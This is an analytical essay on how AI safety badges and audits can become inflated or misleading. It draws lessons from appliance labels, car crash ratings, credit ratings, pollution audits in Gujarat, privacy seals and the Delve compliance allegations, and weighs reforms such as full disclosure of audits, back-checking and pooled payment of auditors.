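The Environmental Protection Agency, which runs the programme, raised the requirement twice during the period he studied. Before 2004, a refrigerator had to use 10% less electricity than the legal limit to earn the label. The agency increased this to 15% in January 2004 and 20% in April 2008, usually giving about a year's notice. Manufacturers began selling models that met the new requirement in the year it was announced and dropped models that lost the label after it took effect, so models stayed clustered at the requirement as it rose.

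The label therefore seems to improve some products and hold others back. Over time, fewer models were at the legal minimum and more were at the ENERGY STAR line, although Houde notes that new technology and competition could also explain this. Houde warns in a related working paper, *The Incidence of Coarse Certification*, that a coarse label may crowd out high quality.

Part of the reason is what buyers pay attention to. American refrigerators also carry a mandatory label showing their estimated running costs. In *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*, Houde (2018) found that the Energy Star label may help some buyers pay attention to energy use but may discourage others from working through the more detailed cost figures. Publishing an AI developer's detailed scores beside its badge may likewise do little if most buyers look only at the badge.

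Bunching is probably harder to see among AI developers, because no single measurement captures their safety and a dozen companies are too few to form a visible cluster. But a developer that chooses the scope of its own certificate has even more ways to pass than a refrigerator maker. The letter cut-offs in the AI Safety Index are a less predictable target, because a company can't know how seven reviewers will judge its work.

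### Euro NCAP's stars

Re-basing means raising a tier's requirements, as ENERGY STAR did, so that the tier again separates better holders from worse ones. Euro NCAP, which has tested new cars in Europe since 1997 and awards up to five stars, does this regularly. Its secretary general, Michiel van Ratingen, has said that it re-examines its criteria every three years.

Euro NCAP's *InReview 2025* reports that under the rules that applied from 2023 to 2025, 118 of 166 cars (71%) got the top rating of five stars, 41 got four and seven got three. The annual share with five stars fell from 82% in 2023 to 68% in 2024, then rose to 70% in 2025. Euro NCAP had made these rules more demanding than the previous ones, for instance by adding tests with motorcycles and a requirement to detect children left in the car. The high share of five-star ratings therefore suggests that manufacturers had improved,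 at least at what Euro NCAP tests.

In 2026 Euro NCAP introduced stricter rules that give a car separate percentages for safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and safety after a crash, and require a minimum in each. Previously, a good average was enough to make up for a weak area (Gemelli, *Nuovi test Euro NCAP 2026*, 2026). Even so, nine of the ten cars in the November 2026 results got five stars. The table gives the scores of four of them, from Virgilio's *Euro NCAP, pioggia di 5 stelle per la sicurezza* (2026).

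| Car | Safe driving | Crash avoidance | Crash protection | After a crash | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz GLE | 74% | 87% | 90% | 92% | 5 |
| Škoda Peaq | 65% | 78% | 94% | 92% | 5 |
| Kia Seltos | 67% | 71% | 84% | 90% | 5 |
| Nissan Leaf | 59% | 58% | 78% | 85% | 4 |

The GLE and the Seltos differ by 16 points in crash avoidance, which a buyer can see in the percentages but not in the stars. The stars also depend on temporarily easier targets. La Tribune Auto's *Le protocole d'évaluation Euro NCAP des technologies de sécurité embarquées profondément renforcé* explains that a car will need at least 80% in all four areas from 2028, with a "soft landing" in 2026 and 2027 that lowers the targets for the first two areas. None of the ten cars reached 80% for safe driving, so none would get five stars in 2028 with its present scores. ecomento's *Euro NCAP* (2026) reports that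 the GLE already meets the requirements for 2027.

In the November results, 90% of cars earned five stars, compared with 71% under the old rules. But ten cars are a small sample and the easier targets still apply, so it is too early to conclude that the stricter scheme has failed to distinguish between cars, and the 2028 results will be a clearer test.

### What re-basing costs

When a scheme changes its requirements, the same grade means different things in different years. Thierry Koskas, then head of Citroën, complained in Autocar's *Euro NCAP standards threatening small, affordable cars* that the previous C3 had earned four stars but would now get none. Its rating would fall even though the car had not become more dangerous. A buyer comparing an old four-star car with a new three-star one could easily choose the less protective of the two.

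Transparency Index scores likewise stopped being comparable with those from earlier years when the index's team made some questions harder in 2025. A scheme can reduce this problem by putting the year of its rules on every badge and by grading developers once under both the old and new requirements, so that readers can see how far the standard moved. Grading a dozen developers twice would be tedious but feasible.

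Companies that hold a grade also have reason to resist losing it. Koskas and Denis Le Vot, then head of Dacia, argued that the technology needed for top ratings could make their cars less affordable, and Koskas saw no need to go beyond the law. Richard Billyeald, a Euro NCAP board member, replied that legislation has to set a very low bar and that the ratings exist to push carmakers beyond it. The manufacturers' point about cost is fair, but people can still buy a cheap car with a three-star rating.

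Even independent rating bodies face this pressure. Euro NCAP (2023) wrote that its plans depended on industry engagement, and that it had designed its new method to avoid a "too-radical impact" on future cars' stars. Announcing changes in advance also has a drawback, because some manufacturers evidently hurried to get their cars rated under the old rules. Euro NCAP tested 41 cars in 2024 and 108 in 2025, and it attributes the increase partly to the announcement of tighter rules for 2026.

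Companies may also try to influence how strict the next tier is. Houde raises the possibility that appliance makers hold back efficient designs so that the regulator will think a stricter requirement isn't achievable. AI developers could do this more easily, because outsiders know less about what safeguards are possible. A certifier with only a dozen potential customers would also find it hard to offend several at once.

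Adding a higher tier, as in the gold example, avoids some of these problems because no developer loses its badge and the old minimum keeps its meaning. But developers in the old top tier would then be in second place, so they would have reason to oppose the new tier too.

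## Why ratings inflate and what reduces it

A tier can lose its meaning without any announced change to its requirements. A developer may try several auditors and publish only the most favorable result, an auditor may pass a client because it depends on that client's fees, or the criteria may gradually become easier to meet.

### How honest auditors can produce an inflated rating

Ratings shopping means approaching several raters or auditors and publishing only the most favourable result. It can inflate ratings even when every auditor is honest. In the earlier badge example, half of all developers are sound, and an auditor passes 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones. If each developer has one audit, a developer that passes has a 75% chance of being sound.

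Now suppose each developer can try up to three auditors whose mistakes are unrelated. A sound developer fails all three audits only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), so it gets a pass it can publish 99.9% of the time. An unsound developer fails all three 34.3% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so it gets a pass 65.7% of the time. The chance that a developer with a pass is sound is then 99.9 / (99.9 + 65.7), or 60%, even though no auditor has lied or lowered its standard.

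The same three audits would be very informative if developers had to publish all of them. The table shows what buyers would see in a market of 100 sound and 100 unsound developers, each with three audits.

| Passes out of three | Sound developers | Unsound developers | Chance that such a developer is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.9 | 2.7 | 96% |
| 2 | 24.3 | 18.9 | 56% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 44.1 | 6% |
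| 0 | 0.1 | 34.3 | 0.3% |

A developer with one pass and two failures is almost certainly unsound, but if it publishes only the pass, it looks the same as a developer that passed all three. Suppose a buyer starts with one bit of uncertainty about whether a developer is sound. One audit per developer removes 0.30 bits of it, and three published audits remove 0.62. If each developer has three audits but publishes only the best one, they remove just 0.19.

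A buyer who knows about ratings shopping can lower its estimate from 75% to 60%, but many buyers won't. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, divide investors into sophisticated ones, who allow for the rating agencies' conflicts of interest, and trusting ones, who take ratings at face value. A pension fund manager may be trusting simply because their pay hardly depends on returns, which gives them little reason to investigate further. The same may be true of a purchasing officer who only needs a supplier's certificate for the file.

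Developers gain from shopping for a rating only if auditors disagree. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) modeled rating agencies that all report truthfully and showed that noisier information gives sellers more room to shop. A second opinion would not help a developer if every auditor reached the same verdict, whether because the test was precise or because they all ran the same flawed test and made the same mistake. Bolton and colleagues use this idea to explain why shopping was a bigger danger for complicated mortgage products than for ordinary company bonds, which agencies rated by more standard methods. AI safety audits are closer to the mortgage products because their methods are new and their results uncertain.

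In the credit market, a rating agency typically earned its fee only if the seller published the rating. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, acknowledged in 2008 that a lot of ratings shopping went on and that the market did not know which agencies had seen a product but were not chosen to rate it.

There seems to be no documented case of a leading AI developer shopping for a safety audit, but some of the conditions for it exist. Several certifiers offer ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and a company can withdraw after a private preliminary evaluation. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators work under individually negotiated contracts that often limit what they can disclose, so outsiders can't tell how many assessments went unpublished. Shopping is harder for the deeper assessments because evaluators specialise. Apollo Research mainly tests for deception and SecureBio for biological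 risks, so a developer can't easily get several opinions on either subject, though it can still choose which subjects to have examined.

A scheme could require developers to publish every audit result and to register each audit before it starts, so that a missing report would be visible. Auditors could still hint at their likely verdict in informal conversations before anyone signs a contract. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent auditor shopping, and those terms would need to cover these conversations too.

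### When an auditor gains by passing an unsound developer

An auditor may also inflate a rating to collect a client's fee. In Bolton and colleagues' model, a rating agency has privately concluded that a product is bad. If it reports this, the seller refuses to buy the rating, and the agency earns no fee but keeps its reputation. If it reports that the product is good, it collects the fee but loses future business if the product fails and investors discover the lie.

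Let *F* be the fee at stake, *R* the value of the agency's future business and *q* the chance of exposure. An honest report leaves the agency with *R*, while an inflated one leaves it with *F* + (1 − *q*)*R* on average. Inflating is therefore more profitable when *F* > *qR*.

In an AI version with invented numbers, an auditor earns a $2 million fee only if the developer passes, and it would lose future business worth $10 million if it were exposed for inflating the rating. The auditor believes that the developer is unsound and has an 80% chance of being right. An unsound developer has a 25% chance of a visible incident, after which outsiders have a 50% chance of proving that the auditor knew. The chance of exposure is therefore 10% (80% × 25% × 50%). An honest report is worth $10 million to the auditor and an inflated one $11 million ($2 million plus 90% of $10 million), so the auditor gains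 by inflating. If the chance of exposure were 30%, the inflated report would be worth $9 million, which is less than the honest one.

Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can always tell whether the agency lied once a product fails, and they admit this assumption is somewhat extreme. In the AI example, it would double the chance of exposure to 20%, the point at which the auditor is indifferent between lying and reporting honestly. In practice, outsiders would find it harder to prove what an auditor knew.

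Reputation is an especially weak check on inflated ratings when the risk is a rare disaster. If the chance of a visible incident were 1% instead of 25%, the chance of exposure would fall to 0.4%, and the expected cost of inflating would be only $40,000. An auditor who passed a developer with poor protection against a catastrophe would probably never face consequences.

### Why a market with few developers makes this worse

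An auditor that fails a client may lose years of repeat business, not just one fee. For example, two auditors might each expect $10 million of future business, one from 100 equal clients and the other from five. Each must decide whether to pass an unsound client, knowing that if it does, there is a 10% chance it will be exposed and lose all its business.

| | 100 clients | Five clients |
|---|---|---|
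| Business left after failing the client | $9.9 million | $8 million |
| Expected business after passing the client | $9 million | $9 million |
| More profitable choice | Fail it | Pass it |

In this version, an auditor profits from inflating a rating whenever the client's share of its business exceeds the chance of exposure. An auditor with twelve equal clients, each providing 8.3% of its business, would have only a slight incentive to be honest. The auditor has more to lose if it also sells the client other services or works with it elsewhere. Accenture, for instance, could lose more than its assessment fee by criticising Anthropic, because the two companies also run a joint business group.

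The credit market before 2008 was similarly concentrated. In a sample that the US Securities and Exchange Commission studied, 12 banks and other arrangers accounted for 80% of the business in securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit). Bolton and colleagues report that He, Qian and Strahan (2009) found that mortgage securities from larger sellers did significantly worse than those from smaller sellers in the boom years of 2004 to 2006. This fits the theory that rating agencies were more generous to important clients, although large sellers might have had worse products for other reasons.

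An auditor with other sources of income can better afford to lose a client. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) show in *Rating the raters* that concern for reputation disciplines a rating agency only if a large enough part of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. When those ratings become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates once its reputation is good enough. A good reputation makes a false rating worth buying, so an agency can spend years building trust and then profit from it by inflating ratings.

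One argument for using auditors with many other clients, such as BSI, which certifies companies of all kinds, is that they have less to lose from offending any one developer than a specialist that works only on AI. But the specialist knows much more about AI. A general auditor may miss a problem that the specialist would find, and that is as bad for the public as a specialist hiding it.

More auditors won't necessarily help either. Bolton and colleagues find that two competing agencies can serve the market worse than one, because sellers can shop between them. They cite Becker and Milbourn (2009), who found that ratings rose as the agency Fitch won market share from its two larger rivals. Brundage and colleagues want the number of AI auditors to grow quickly, which could worsen ratings inflation if it happened before developers had to disclose every audit.

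### Evidence from structured finance

The best-known evidence on rating inflation comes from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which banks created by pooling loans or bonds and dividing the claims on each pool into slices called tranches. Investors in the top tranche receive their money first, so they lose money only after losses wipe out the tranches below. Suppose a $100 million pool has a $70 million top tranche rated AAA, the highest grade. The lower tranches absorb the first $30 million of losses. If the rating agency lets the bank enlarge the AAA tranche to $80 million, the lower tranches absorb only the first $20 million, but the top tranche is still rated AAA.

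Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the sizes of the AAA tranches of 916 CDOs with the sizes implied by a top rating agency's own model. The agency often adjusted the model's result upwards. In a draft covering CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, Griffin and Tang reported that the AAA tranches were on average 12.1% larger than the model implied. According to Bolton and colleagues' summary of an early version, the adjustment grew from 6% in 2003 to 18.2% in 2007.

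An analyst can have good reasons to override a model, for example if it ignores some protection for investors. But the factors Griffin and Tang considered likely did not explain the adjustments. CDOs for which the model supported only a small AAA tranche received the largest adjustments, and CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. If the analysts had been correcting the model's mistakes, these CDOs should have performed about as well as the others.

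A second comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of financial incentives. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared an agency's ratings division with its surveillance department, which had different incentives. The ratings division made more favourable assumptions about the CDOs, and those it treated most favourably were more likely to be downgraded later. The difference between the departments was not explained by changes in the underlying assets, long gaps between their reports or the market's collapse in 2007. Because both departments belonged to one agency, differences in expertise between firms can't explain it either, though the departments may have differed in other ways.

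The evidence for shopping is less clear. *The Credit Rating Crisis* found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008, as one would expect if sellers had hidden a second, harsher opinion. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. Defaults are probably a better guide to quality than downgrades by January 2008, because agencies decide when to downgrade a security and many of the losses came after that date.

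The second study suggests that agencies also catered to sellers by matching each other's leniency. Moody's and S&P often disagreed about the risks in a CDO but typically approved AAA tranches of the same size, and an agency raised its result above what its own model produced when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. This weakens the common safeguard of using two auditors. A second pass makes an AI developer look better checked, but it adds little if each auditor was afraid of being the stricter one.

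### How criteria become easier to meet

Even an honest auditor with no financial stake can award an inflated pass if the criteria are too easy. This may happen when the auditor checks a developer only against the developer's own safety framework. Brundage and colleagues report that these frameworks often set the threshold for unacceptable risk very high and make vague claims about safeguards.

Supposedly neutral standards can also come from people who stand to gain from them. Contributors to the assurance-level proposal include people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, which all have a stake in auditing. They contributed as individuals, and their organisations did not necessarily endorse the paper. Auditors also have different incentives from developers, because they gain from longer and more frequent inspections, while developers gain from easier ones. Excluding both groups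 would leave few people who know how to write a workable test. Brundage and colleagues instead propose a non-profit body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The government would have final approval of its standards.

Some criteria weaken because they depend on what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to other companies' models, and warn that this could weaken standards collectively. If every developer promises not to release a model more than 10% riskier than the most dangerous one already available, the first release could raise the risk from 100 to 110, and the second to 121. By the eighth release, the risk could reach 214, more than double the starting level, without any developer breaking its promise.

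The reason for such rules is sensible, since one developer's decision to hold back a model may protect few people if criminals can already use an equally dangerous one. But the rules would be safer if they also set a fixed limit on risk, because outsiders could then see any later weakening. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear justification. They want developers to publish a log of changes and the reasons for them, so that outsiders can tell a justified revision from a retreat.

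Developers can also learn to pass a particular test. Suppose a scheme requires filters to block 90 of the same 100 published dangerous requests every year. A developer tunes its filter until it blocks 98 of them, but the filter still blocks only 60 of 100 new requests of the same difficulty. Within a few years, every developer might pass without getting much better at stopping unfamiliar attacks.

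Auditors can detect this by adding unpublished requests and comparing the scores on the two sets. A gap of 38 points would be strong evidence that the developer had prepared for the published list rather than the danger. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and keep some of their methods private. Readers can't check a secret test, but an auditor could publish old requests once it has replaced them. Some checks also need to be unannounced. For example, a developer's system for spotting abuse across many accounts is hard to test fairly if the auditor's accounts get special treatment.

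A company can also change what the auditor examines. In Bolton and colleagues' model, a seller whose product gets a bad rating can split off a tranche just safe enough to earn a good rating and keep the risky remainder. A developer does something similar when it seeks a certificate only for its best-protected product.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) provides the strongest evidence that changing auditors' incentives can reduce inflation. The evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required heavily polluting plants to have an annual audit by a private firm. The firm measured each plant's emissions and reported them to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor.

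The researchers worked with the regulator for two years on a sample of 473 plants. They randomly selected about half of the plants for a new system, and the rest continued to hire their own auditors. The new system made several changes together:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, whatever they reported.
- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
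- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their reports were.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, such as soot and dust, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit.

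Besides making paperwork more accurate, the new system led plants to reduce their air and water pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate amount compared with the usual differences between plants. The biggest polluters made most of the reductions.

This evidence is much stronger than the evidence from CDOs because the plants were selected at random. The two groups were alike on average at the start, so other differences between them are unlikely to explain the result. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the problem was the incentives rather than a few dishonest firms. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so it is impossible to tell how much random assignment, central payment or back-checking would have achieved alone.

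### Which parts AI auditors could copy

Back-checking is the easiest part to copy. In the five-client example, an auditor expected $9 million after passing an unsound client and $8 million after failing it. Suppose a second team rechecks a random 20% of audits and detects a false pass 80% of the time. The chance of exposure rises from 10% to about 24%, and the expected value of passing the client falls to about $7.6 million, so the auditor now does better by failing it. Random checks at this rate wouldn't be enough for an auditor that depended on one client for half of its income, because it would still do better by passing that client.

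A back-check needs something that a second person can measure, which in Gujarat was the concentration of a pollutant. An AI auditor's second team could rerun a sample of tests, confirm which model version the first team examined, and check whether a manager approved a release. The developer would need to keep a frozen copy of the model, because the public version might change within weeks. But no instrument can measure whether a company's plan for controlling a future model is adequate, and two competent experts could honestly disagree about it. Back-checking, like a bonus for accuracy, would therefore improve the factual parts of an audit more than its overall judgement.

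Central payment would also transfer fairly easily, since developers could pay into a pool that pays the auditors. The fee would have to cover careful work, because underpaid auditors would still have a reason to cut corners, even with no reason to please the developer.

Random assignment is harder because it needs several auditors who can do the same job. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on independent safety evaluation of the most advanced AI, including 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. If only one organisation can test for a particular danger, random assignment isn't possible. For more common skills, such as checking records or testing filters, a pool could draw a team from several organisations so that the developer doesn't choose all of its inspectors. Each additional team would also learn some of the developer's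 secrets, raising the risk of a leak.

The legal setting also differs. Gujarat's plants had to be audited and could not leave the scheme when the auditors became stricter. A developer in a voluntary scheme can refuse an auditor it expects to be harsh, although regulation may remove that choice in some places. The Gujarat regulator could also punish polluters, which is presumably part of why honest reports led to cleaner plants. An accurate but confidential audit of an AI developer might change much less.

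Repeating the experiment with AI developers would be difficult because a dozen companies are too few to divide into two comparable groups. Researchers could randomise individual checks instead. If twelve developers each had 50 claims to verify, auditors chosen by the developers could check a random half and auditors assigned from a pool could check the rest. A third team could then recheck a sample from each half. These 600 checks would be less informative than checks on 600 separate companies, since checks within one developer have much in common, but they could show whether letting developers choose their auditors changes the results.

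### Who else could pay

A modest reform is to keep payment by the audited company but fix the fee in advance. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, agreed with the three main rating agencies that sellers would pay upfront for the initial analysis of their products. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the reason to inflate, because the agency earns the same whatever it reports. Sellers could still shop around for the best rating, so they would also have to disclose every rating they paid for. An agency paid in advance might also do careless work, so somebody has to supervise its methods.

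Another acknowledged weakness lies outside the model. An agency that deals with the same seller repeatedly may inflate this year's rating to win next year's contract. This is the main danger when a dozen AI developers need frequent audits. Upfront fees would work better if someone other than the developer chose the auditor. Mathis and colleagues recommend a "platform-pays" model, in which sellers pay a central platform and the platform hires the rating agency.

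Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives for AI in an appendix on payment. They think payment by insurers deserves particular attention, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. This is persuasive for harms that the insurer covers. But if a policy pays at most $50 million and a disaster causes $5 billion of damage, the insurer bears only 1% of the loss. It therefore has little reason to pay for a closer look at how damage above its limit might occur. It might also keep the findings to itself, since rival insurers could use a published audit to set their own prices.

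Companies that use AI in high-stakes work could pay for ratings instead. Cole and Cooley (2023), in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, show that payment by investors is efficient if it can overcome free-riding, in which people benefit from information that others have bought. Otherwise, it produces too few ratings. AI buyers would face the same problem. If 1,000 companies each valued an audit at $10,000, it would be worth $10 million to them together, more than enough to justify a price of $5 million. But each would prefer to let the others pay, and none would pay $5 million alone. Even if they split the price at $5,000 each, they would have little reason to pay for protecting strangers.

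An industry-wide levy avoids free-riding because every developer has to contribute. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an industry body or an independent organisation could administer it, and that even a small levy could pay for many more auditors. For example, a 0.1% levy on $100 billion in annual revenue would raise $100 million, more than the yearly budget of the UK's AI Security Institute, which they put at £66 million. However, if the developers controlled the industry body, they could still act together to appoint lenient auditors.

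A pool run by a regulator is the closest to the Gujarat system, so it has the best evidence behind it. An auditor's income would not depend on satisfying any one developer. The regulator would need enough expertise to know which auditors are competent, and it could come under pressure from companies or politicians. Publishing the assignment rules and the back-check results would make favouritism easier to detect.

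Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of these models yet because there is so little evidence about how well they work. That caution is reasonable when choosing a permanent system, but it is a weaker reason to change nothing. Disclosing all audits, limiting other business between auditors and clients, and doing random back-checks would help under any method of payment. The proposal also calls for auditors to disclose financial relationships and for waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers.

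### The limits of donor-funded and state-funded raters

Raters that developers don't pay, such as the Future of Life Institute, still have to please donors and supporters. A donor worried about human extinction may fund work on loss of control and neglect fraud or discrimination, and a campaigning organisation may attract more support when its findings are alarming. These pressures can make ratings too narrow or too harsh, whereas payment by developers tends to make them too generous. A fixed, published method limits both kinds of bias but does not remove them, because somebody still has to choose what to measure.

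Unpaid evaluators can also become dependent on developers, because they need access to unreleased models and internal records, and a developer that provides this voluntarily can refuse it next time. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their conclusions or avoid findings that could jeopardize future access. The condition for inflation applies here too, with the value of future access in place of the fee. A donor can't replace a developer's permission to examine its models. Guaranteed access, through law or a long contract that the developer can't cancel because of a bad report, would address this problem more directly than a different source of funding.

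Government evaluators sometimes have more resources than private ones. The UK's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, according to Brundage and colleagues, which is more than METR and Apollo Research combined. State evaluators also often have security expertise that private groups lack. But they tend to focus on their own country's priorities, and a government that hopes to attract AI companies may not welcome damaging findings about them. Governments rarely publish their assessments, although the UK institute publishes more than most. Unpublished assessments may help officials, but buyers can't use them to compare developers.

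These raters have different reasons to err, so agreement between them can be useful evidence. If an auditor paid by the developer, a donor-funded evaluator and a government institute all report the same weakness, their separate biases are unlikely to explain it. If all three find no problems, their agreement is weaker evidence, because they may all have relied on the developer to show them what to examine.

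## Weak companies that seek badges, and badges that are faked

A badge can mislead buyers even if every auditor is honest and the standard never changes, because companies choose whether to apply. An easy-to-get badge does little for a company with a good name but may do a lot for one that buyers distrust. If mostly distrusted companies apply, badge holders can be less safe on average than companies without the badge, which is another form of adverse selection.

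### When badge holders are worse than non-holders

A company has reason to apply for a badge when *pB* > *C*, where *p* is its chance of passing, *B* is the money the badge would bring in and *C* is the cost of applying. Suppose a certifier again passes 90% of sound developers and 30% of unsound ones, and applying costs $10,000. The badge brings $50,000 of extra business to an unknown developer but only $5,000 to a well-known one.

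| Developers | Number | Expected gain (*pB*) | Apply? | Badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known and sound | 80 | $4,500 | No | 0 |
| Well-known and unsound | 20 | $1,500 | No | 0 |
| Unknown and sound | 20 | $45,000 | Yes | 18 |
| Unknown and unsound | 80 | $15,000 | Yes | 24 |

Of the 42 badge holders, 18 (43%) are sound, compared with 82 of the 158 other developers (52%). Sound applicants are three times as likely to pass as unsound ones, but unsound developers are four times as likely to apply. Badge holders are less likely to be sound than other developers whenever the ratio between application rates is larger than the ratio between pass rates.

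Among unknown developers, 43% of those with the badge are sound, compared with only 3% of those without it, so the badge still helps a buyer choosing among them. But it misleads a buyer who treats it as a reason to prefer an unknown developer to a well-known one.

Raising the cost to $16,000 would deter the unsound developers, who expect to gain only $15,000, but not the unknown sound ones. This works only because the certifier can partly tell the two groups apart. If it passed every applicant, both groups would expect $50,000, and any fee that deterred one would deter the other. Revocation can also help. If the certifier withdrew half of the undeserved badges before their holders gained anything from them, an unsound developer's expected gain would fall to $7,500, less than the original cost.

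### TRUSTe's privacy seals

TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman tested whether sites with the seal were safer. He compared TRUSTe's customers with the other sites on a list of more than 500,000 popular websites. He measured safety with SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically downloaded software from websites and gave them fresh email addresses to see whether spam followed.

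SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of sites with a TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. Most sites with the seal were fine, but choosing a site for its seal more than doubled a visitor's risk of picking a bad one. Edelman still found a significant gap when he compared only complex commercial sites, which have more ways to mistreat visitors because they offer downloads and collect addresses. He also found that sites with a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, which checked applicants more carefully, were slightly safer than average.

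The two measures don't quite match. TRUSTe mainly examined what a site's privacy policy disclosed, so a site could disclose an unpleasant practice and keep its seal. The seals may have been accurate about disclosure and still have attracted the wrong sites.

In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual review of seal holders more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 without admitting or denying the allegations, and said it had missed fewer than a tenth of the reviews due in that period. The case doesn't confirm Edelman's result, because his data came from early 2006 and the Commission did not compare sites with and without the seal. It does show how long a certifier's lapses can last when the public sees only the seal, since the earliest alleged lapses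 were about eight years old by the time of the settlement.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The main American chemical trade association adopted a program called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to pledge to follow its codes on pollution and safety. In the early years, no outsider verified that members followed the codes, and the association did not expel those that didn't.

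Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using official data on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. Members polluted more than other companies of similar size in the same industries, and they improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began.

The first finding fits adverse selection, though not perfectly, because Responsible Care came with membership in an association that companies also joined for lobbying and other services. The second finding, about conduct after joining, suggests that a member could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

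Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), compared members' plants with statistically similar plants of non-members and estimated that the programme raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. But in a companion study of industrial accidents, they found that it cut members' accidents by about three per 100 plants a year, or 69%. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, whereas emissions mostly harm the neighbours. An AI scheme could similarly improve a developer's protection against theft of its models while doing little to prevent harm to the public.

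Requiring outside checks seems to change which companies join a certification program. Michael Toffel's *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* (2006) examined thousands of American factories and ISO 14001, a standard for managing environmental effects that requires an independent audit. Companies that adopted it already had better environmental records than others, and they improved further after adopting it. This is encouraging for ISO/IEC 42001, which works in much the same way, but an AI developer's safeguards are harder to measure than a factory's emissions.

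### The allegations against Delve

A company that cannot earn a badge may be able to get one with false evidence. In March 2026, anonymous former customers of Delve, a start-up that sells software for passing security audits, accused it of providing such evidence on a large scale. Investors had valued the company at $300 million.

Most of the accusations concern SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. Many buyers treat these reports as certificates, though Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* points out that, strictly speaking, they are not.

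In *Delve* (2026), the group, writing as DeepDelver, alleges that the company Delve gave clients ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place and wrote auditors' conclusions before the clients had described their systems. Audit firms then allegedly signed without checking. Delve's software also let new clients publish a web page listing security measures before doing any work on them.

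The evidence comes from a spreadsheet that Delve accidentally left public. It linked to 494 SOC 2 reports, and DeepDelver found the same sentence about security software in 493 of them. All 259 reports that tested controls over a period also stated that the client had no significant staff changes in that time, which is harder to explain as ordinary boilerplate. If only 5% of companies make such a change in a typical audit period, the chance that none of 259 did is about 1 in 590,000.

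The match is strong evidence that the text came from a template. It is weaker evidence of fraud. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, described the leaked files as drafts, and an auditor could in principle have replaced the template's conclusions after doing real tests. DeepDelver argues that a draft shouldn't contain an auditor's conclusions, and that audit firms signed the same text. Comparing the drafts with the final reports and the auditors' records would settle much of the dispute.

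Delve denies wrongdoing. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports the company's response that independent auditors, whom customers can choose, are responsible for the final opinions, and that it supplied standard templates rather than pre-filled evidence. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), reported that on 3 April the founders blamed "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower".

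Even Delve's client list is uncertain. IANS reported that it included well-known AI start-ups and NASDAQ-listed companies. Inc.'s *The Delve scandal* names the AI company Lovable among clients that announced they were moving to rivals, but Infinity Compliance reports that Lovable said it is not a Delve customer. Both reports could be true if Lovable had already left.

### What anyone has established about Delve since

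No court, regulator or professional body appears to have ruled on the allegations. Chio called them unproven in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (May 2026), although he runs a company that sells supplier-checking tools and could gain from distrust of SOC 2. Y Combinator, the investment programme that had backed Delve, removed it, which one founder described as "parting ways", but this was a business decision, not a finding of fraud. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* mentions a class action, but it treats the allegations as proven, so it is weak evidence even that the lawsuit exists.

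The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which writes the rules for SOC 2 reports, has responded mainly with guidance. Pearlman's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* describes a notice in which the institute promised to act against members if it found that auditors in such a case were unlicensed or had broken professional standards. The institute had already recognised the general danger in February 2026, when Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* warned auditors that impossible deadlines, or a software company's promise of a favourable result, could call their independence into question.

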